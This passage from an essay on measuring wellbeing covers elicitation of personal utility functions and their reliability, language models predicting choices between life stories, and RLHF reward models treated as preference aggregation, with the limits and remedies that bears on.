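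Suppose she gives pain 100 points and the other headings 50, 50, 25 and 25. Pain then has a weight of 100/250 = 0.4. If she gives 60 points to going from extreme to moderate pain and 40 to going from moderate pain to none, moderate pain lowers her score by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for full health, a life whose only problem is moderate pain scores 0.84. Ten ratings are enough to score all 243 states. The 76 interviews in the pilot study, held in people's homes in England, took 46 minutes on average, including further questions to find where each person would place being dead.

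The calculation assumes that the losses from different problems add up. Devlin and colleagues tested this by asking respondents to compare an improvement for someone with no other problems with the same improvement for someone who also had a moderate problem of another kind. If the losses added up, respondents should have been indifferent. In the two versions of the question, 18% and 12% were indifferent, while 72% and 75% thought the improvement was better when there was no other problem.

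This evidence against adding up is weaker than it looks. The option most people chose also ended in better health, so some of them may have been judging the final state instead of the improvement. Some respondents also said they couldn't see how the options differed.

Researchers have since made the method quicker by moving it online. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* reports a pilot study in which 50 people took about seven minutes each, and their personal value sets predicted 80% of their choices between health states. In *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, Schneider, Devlin and van Hout (2024) constructed value sets for 874 people and predicted 78% of the choices held back for testing. As in the 2025 survey, preferences varied greatly between people, and demographics explained little of this variation.

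A personal value set is of limited use, though, if it changes each time the person takes the survey. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions*, gave 220 Germans the same survey twice, two weeks apart. It covered nine aspects of health and wellbeing with five levels each, or 1,953,125 possible states, and took about 14 minutes to summarise each person's preferences over them in 36 numbers. Only 42% of participants put the same aspect first both times. For five of the nine aspects, individual weights agreed poorly between the two surveys. The average weights hardly changed, because individual errors largely cancelled out.

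Moolla and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.26 between people's two rankings of all the states. This is surprisingly low, since anyone who prefers fewer problems should rank most states in roughly the same order each time. Carelessness may explain some of the instability, as 24 of the 220 people reported a different level of education the second time, and probably few of them had gained a qualification in the two weeks between.

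Repeating the survey would help if people's errors were independent and their preferences stayed the same. Suppose 40% of the variation in a weight reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise, which is at the top of the range that Moolla and colleagues call poor. Averaging six surveys would raise the share to

(6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8

at a cost of about an hour and a half per person. That would be expensive for a national survey but not impossible, and it is a very different sort of obstacle from ranking 10⁷⁷ lives. If people are working out their preferences as they answer, as Devlin and colleagues believe, some of the instability may remain however often they repeat the survey. In that case there is no complete ranking waiting for researchers to find, and a faithful measure cannot be expected to contain one.

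### More answers do not make people comparable

Suppose Nadia and Owen had unlimited patience and ranked every possible life and every lottery between lives. Researchers could then build an index for each of them without restricting what they cared about or how those things combined, and could use the lottery rankings to give it a cardinal scale. The two indexes would still not show who was better off, because their rankings could not reveal Jevons's multiplier.

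Van der Deijl recognises that economists and philosophers dispute whether a comparable measure could exist at all. He also counts comparability among the features that make a measure more demanding, because comparing people requires a scale with fixed ends, like the ICECAP-A's scale from 0 to 1. Researchers would need a full map of someone's preferences, he says, to tell how far her life is from each end.

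That overstates how much work a common scale takes. To place Nadia's present life between the best and worst lives on the list, a researcher could offer her lotteries between those two lives and vary the probability of the best one until she found a lottery as good as the life she has. Ten answers would determine that probability to within about a thousandth. She might find such extreme lives hard to imagine, and her caution about gambling might affect the result, but she would not have to rank the lives in between. Her answers can't show that the best life for her is as good as the best life for Owen. The researcher has to stipulate that, which doesn't require asking anyone more questions.

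A measure can also be affordable without supporting comparisons between people. Asking someone how satisfied she is with her life takes a few seconds, so it costs little. But *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* points out that researchers who average the scores rarely justify treating a point as worth the same to everyone.

A government with a larger survey budget could therefore follow Nadia's own preferences more closely, but the extra money wouldn't help it compare her with Owen. To do that, it would have to make an ethical judgement, such as choosing good health as the reference for equivalent income. It could make that judgement and still use Nadia's own weights instead of the public's.

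### Asking a language model instead

A computer program that could predict people's choices would reduce the cost further. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, on choices between the life stories of fictional people. A research assistant had written 28 basic stories, each a few paragraphs long, about such things as work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers randomly varied the income, the age at death and several other details. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves, and many of them returned four weeks later to compare more. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. The survey results had not been published, so the model could not have learned them in training.

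Different people agreed on 61% of pairs and disagreed on 39%, which gives a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between a person's choice and GPT-5.4's was higher, at 0.33 when the model answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first.

GPT-5.4 did better partly because its answers are less noisy than people's. When respondents saw the same pair again, they made the same choice only 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues model this by assuming that people answer at random 30% of the time and otherwise follow their real preferences. They estimate that on an average pair, 80% of people really prefer one life and 20% the other, and that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers at once and 92% when it reasons first. These estimates depend on the model of noise and have standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

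GPT-5.4's choices also implied trade-offs much like people's. When it answered without reasoning first, the income values its choices implied for longer life and for hardship at work were within 50% of the human figures. With reasoning, it predicted choices better but matched these trade-offs less closely, and its choices put significantly more value on long life than people's did. A wellbeing index needs the trade-offs, so the version that predicts choices best may not be the best one to use.

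These results are promising for pooled weights. Because a model doesn't get tired, Abdel Haq and colleagues could question it repeatedly to map which combinations of income and lifespan it treated as equally good. Doing this with people would have been prohibitively expensive. Researchers could use a model in the same way to look for interactions between aspects of wellbeing, then check the important ones with human respondents.

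They could not use GPT-5.4 in place of Nadia. By the study's estimates, even a version that always identified the majority's preference would have a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39 with an individual's choices, because a fifth of people are in the minority on an average pair and individual answers are noisy. The correlation with the person's own answers from four weeks earlier is higher, at 0.49. Telling the model a respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children made no meaningful difference, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to things like money, risk and hardship. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals is "beyond what we can establish".

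A model could still reduce the number of questions Nadia must answer by giving a first estimate of her weights, which her choices could then correct. The 2025 survey similarly combined each respondent's answers with everyone else's.

### How researchers could test the trade-off

To test how much the structural assumptions leave out, researchers could pay a few dozen volunteers to rank all 1,024 possible lives described by five aspects with four levels each. Each ranking would take 9,000 choices, or about 25 hours at ten seconds a choice, spread over some months. The researchers could then check how well 15 numbers from a short survey predicted each person's full ranking, and how much adding interactions between aspects improved the predictions.

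Researchers would also have to repeat some of the choices, because they can't judge how good a prediction is without knowing how consistent people are. A noisy answer matches someone's real preference more often than it matches another noisy answer. So if the British respondents would have made the same choices again only about two-thirds of the time, predicting 78% of them is about as well as any method could do. If they would have repeated 95% of their choices, the personal value sets missed a good deal of what they preferred. The results for five aspects might not extend to 129, but researchers could test a longer list by choosing three aspects at random and checking whether the level of one affected people's trade-offs between the other two.

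The life-story data could provide a better test of whether a language model can learn one person's preferences. Many respondents made 12 choices. Researchers could show a model someone's first six and see whether it predicted the other six better than it did without seeing the first six. Those choices might contain information that the eight attitude questions did not.

None of these studies would show whether Ann is better off than Bob. But researchers could find out how often the choice of reference matters. They could calculate equivalent incomes with every reference that people seriously defend and count how many pairs of people stay in the same order. If nearly all pairs did, governments could identify most of the worst-off people without settling the ethical dispute. They would still have to settle it to rank Ann and Bob, because changing the reference reverses their order.

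## Reward models trained on human preferences

AI developers use people's choices between answers to train language models. Someone reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such judgements to make the model produce more replies of the kind people pick. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually combines everyone's preferences into one set of scores, so it has much the same difficulties as a wellbeing index with pooled weights.

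### From choices to scores

Developers begin with a model that continues text and train it on examples of questions and good answers. They then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the predicted probability that someone prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Developers fit the scores to match people's choices as closely as possible. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small difference in scores can have a large effect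 on the model's answers if the penalty is weak.

RLHF was behind the success of ChatGPT, but it now makes up a smaller part of language model training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "just one piece of post-training", which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Most innovation is now in training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. For open-ended tasks, some developers have a language model grade answers against written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method. Lambert still considers preference training essential for a strong model, especially for tone and style.

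Leading developers still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but does not state how much preference selection contributes. Other teams rely on human judgements only indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its scores from an existing public reward model and collects no new human labels. When a language model replaces human raters, its choices are supposed to stand in for theirs, so the meaning of the scores still matters.

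### What the scores measure

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the reward model's predictions of which answer people will prefer, so a score of 3 is not good or bad in itself. Doubling the scores does change the predictions, because a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 2. The scale therefore looks cardinal, but its unit comes from how consistently people choose, not from how much is at stake for them.

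Suppose 60 people prefer answer A, 40 prefer answer B, and each would choose the same way every time. The reward model should predict A 60% of the time, which requires a lead of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Suppose we could measure how good each answer is for each person on a common scale from 0 to 1. The table shows three ways the same votes could arise.

| How much better A is for each of the 60 | How much better B is for each of the 40 | Average gain from A instead of B | Fitted lead of A |
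|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the top row, 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, so B would be better on average. The reward model still scores A higher than B, by the same amount as in the bottom row. A single person who couldn't decide and chose A 60% of the time would also produce a lead of 0.41. The ICECAP-A researchers also had difficulty telling strong preferences from consistent answers.

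Inconsistent choices can help show how strongly people prefer an answer, because people make more mistakes when they hardly care which one they get. But pooling choices across people loses much of this information. Suppose people choose an answer that is better for them by d with probability 1/(1 + e^−5d). If 32% of them find A better by 1 and 68% find B better by 0.2, about half of all choices will favour A. The same would happen if nobody cared either way, yet here A is better by about 0.18 on average. Halpern and colleagues report that the problem arises whenever the probability of choosing an answer doesn't rise linearly with how much better it is. Adding more raters would not solve it if each made only one comparison.

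### Pooling as a voting rule

With three or more answers, the result also depends on which other answers people compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model with no information about who is choosing ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn with equal probability, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

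Suppose we add answer C, a slightly clumsier version of B. Everyone prefers B to C. The 60 people who prefer A to B also prefer A to C, and the other 40 prefer both B and C to A.

| Answer | Average share of people who prefer it | Fitted score, with A set at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60% | 0 |
| B | (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70% | 0.31 |
| C | (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20% | −1.24 |

B now comes out ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. That would be welcome if the 40 felt strongly, but the result didn't depend on how strongly anyone felt, and a clumsy copy of A would have increased A's lead. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar alternatives, but a developer using it must first decide which answers count as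 similar.

Pooling can also hide a minority's needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which makes most users' answers slightly better but may leave poorer students unable to afford college. The voting rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do in elections.

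A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it can't assign each answer a separate score and instead relies on what it has learned about the answers' features. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that, in a simple model of this kind, the scores that best fit all the comparisons together can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second, which would violate the Pareto principle.

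### How much welfare can pooling lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a training method's distortion as the best average welfare that any fixed way of answering could achieve, divided by the average welfare that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the welfare they could have had. In the paper's model, each person's welfare from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people choose the better of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^−βd), where d is the difference in welfare. A higher β means that they choose the better answer more reliably.

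If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

| β | Chance of choosing an answer that is better by 0.5 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 92% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people make fewer mistakes when choosing. If they never make mistakes, their choices contain no information about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

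Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee than this. When β is large, its worst-case distortion is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum, even without the penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. This method looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote.

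These are worst cases, and real populations may be much easier to serve. The losses are also averages, so some people may gain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) separates users who are worse off under RLHF than under the choice that maximises total welfare from those who are better off. When 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, choosing A harms the 40 and benefits the 60.

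The calculations also assume that we can compare people's welfare. Gölz and colleagues make this possible by putting everyone's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a reasonable convention for a theorem but still a stipulation, like the fixed end points of the ICECAP-A.

### From approval to welfare

Even a perfect record of raters' preferences would show only which answers they prefer. In the 2025 wellbeing survey, people chose between changes to their own lives, whereas raters often judge replies to somebody else's question, and they follow a developer's instructions. In one of Anthropic's public datasets, for example, some comparisons reflect which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Marking an answer as less harmful does not show that the rater prefers it overall.

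One could treat the ratings as evidence about welfare, as Hausman and McPherson treat preferences in general, but raters may not meet the conditions that make preferences good evidence. A contractor rating medical advice for a stranger is not choosing in his own interest and may not know which advice is right. A user rating her own conversations is more likely to meet these conditions, but she may like an answer because it flatters her or sounds confident. If she prefers a reply that recommends the wrong dose of a drug, she has made the same kind of mistake as Leila did with the lemonade.

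For some purposes, approval is probably enough to judge welfare. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation, who could get either a blunt reply or a warm one. If she prefers the warm reply, the blunt one seems better for her only if it would help her prepare. Advice about a career or a marriage is different, because its effects come later and depend on facts the user may not have. To infer welfare from approval in these cases, a developer would need evidence that people are still glad months later that they got the answers they liked.

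### The case against treating preferences as basic

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that bad data is not the only problem. They criticise assumptions they call preferentist: that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences.

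Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. Someone torn between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have no exact rate at which she would trade one for the other. If she is asked to choose anyway, the training data will contain a preference she didn't have before. Her preferences may also change or depend on context, and then it is unclear which ones an assistant should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

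Researchers in the field often skip these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that putting a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Like McQuillin and Sugden, they hold that nobody can correct preferences without making value judgements. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and why, and distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing fads. An assistant using such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues admit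 that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. They warn that this could become paternalism if a system pushed users towards a narrow set of values, so they argue that users and communities should choose the goals. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to hold her to her plan to write every morning, even on days when she would rather chat.

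A preference-satisfaction theorist can accept much of this, because the theory concerns what is good for people and does not require an AI system to give them whatever they ask for. It also allows preferences to rest on reasons and to be incomplete, as the flat-hunter's were. The woman who wants help with her writing has a preference about how her other preferences should affect her, and an assistant that respects it is still following her standards. The theorist must disagree only if a model of flourishing counts something as good for her that she would reject even when well informed. In that case the developer has adopted something close to an objective-list theory.

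### Who would decide instead?

Some people may want to keep preferences at the centre because they worry about developers imposing their own values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks how to avoid "a situation in which some people simply impose their views on others". If developers train a model on what users prefer, they at least have to respond to other people's judgements. If they train it on an account of the good life, they or their advisers have to write that account, and a model with hundreds of millions of users could spread it very widely.

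Anthropic uses post-training to move its models towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, and the document's readers did not choose it. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the first version took its rules from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the current one favours broad values such as wisdom and virtue.

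But developers make many of the important choices in RLHF too. They recruit the raters, write their instructions, select the questions and decide how to combine the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting model does not follow society's preferences. A constitution also has the advantage that anyone can read it and object to a particular passage, whereas few people could work out how much weight a reward model gives to politeness compared with accuracy.

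Whether raters limit the designers' power depends partly on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who act as an extension of the designers, raters who provide evidence and raters who have authority. Raters who only apply the designers' standards to more cases than the designers could check themselves don't limit the designers' power. Raters with authority do, as would a constitution written by an outside body chosen to represent the public.

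Gabriel doesn't think preferences alone are an adequate guide, because people's choices can be mistaken or unethical. He recommends seeking fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. That seems right for deciding what an assistant may do to third parties. It is less convincing for deciding what is good for an individual user, because a fair process can still impose the majority's idea of a good life on her. A negotiated constitution therefore doesn't satisfy non-paternalism, and neither does a poll of other raters.

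### Remedies

A chatbot can give different answers to different people. If 60 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer B, it can give each person their favourite without knowing how strongly anyone feels. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that learns to do this for groups of users, including overlapping ones, from one comparison per person. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives every group the same mixture of answers.

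The method works best when members of a group want the same thing. The developer has to choose the groups in advance, and the 2025 wellbeing survey suggests that age or sex would be a poor basis for them. Users' saved instructions might be better. Personalised answers also don't help when an answer affects other people, such as when one user wants help writing an advertisement that would mislead another. The developer must then weigh one person's interests against another's.

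Asking each person more questions can preserve differences between individuals. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. To find out what a particular rater wants, a developer would need many more. If the rater answered the same comparisons repeatedly, the developer could use her mistakes to estimate how large the differences between the answers were for her, but only relative to her own consistency. Someone with ten times as much at stake, who was a tenth as sensitive to each unit of welfare, would answer in the same way. To compare the two, a developer has to assume that everyone is equally consistent when the same amount is at stake.

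A developer who multiplies people's welfare figures instead of adding them doesn't have to assume that their units are comparable. Suppose one answer gives two people 2 units each, and another gives one of them 3 and the other 1. The totals are equal, but the products are 4 for the even answer and 3 for the uneven one. If one person's figures were ten times larger, the products would be 40 and 30, and the even answer would still rank higher. The developer still needs a cardinal scale for each person and a meaningful zero, and ordinary pairwise choices provide neither.

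| Remedy | Does it follow each person's own preferences? | What allows comparisons between people? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | No, it pools everyone's votes | Its welfare guarantee assumes a common scale from 0 to 1 |
| Different answers for different groups | As far as the group shares them | Nothing is needed if each group agrees on its favourite; otherwise the same assumed scale |
| Many comparisons per person | Yes, if there are enough | An assumption that people are equally consistent |
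| Multiplying welfare instead of adding it | Yes, if the developer can measure each person's welfare | A zero point for each person replaces comparable units |
| Negotiated standards or a constitution | Only if they let users choose their own goals | The judgement of whoever writes them |

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest remedy, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range can be a sign that the raters disagreed or applied different standards. A model trained this way on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data detected the conflict without labels showing which set each comparison came from. If answers about the Pell Grant received a wide range of scores, the college chatbot's developer could be prompted to find out who wants them before training removes them for everyone because the majority mildly dislikes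 them.
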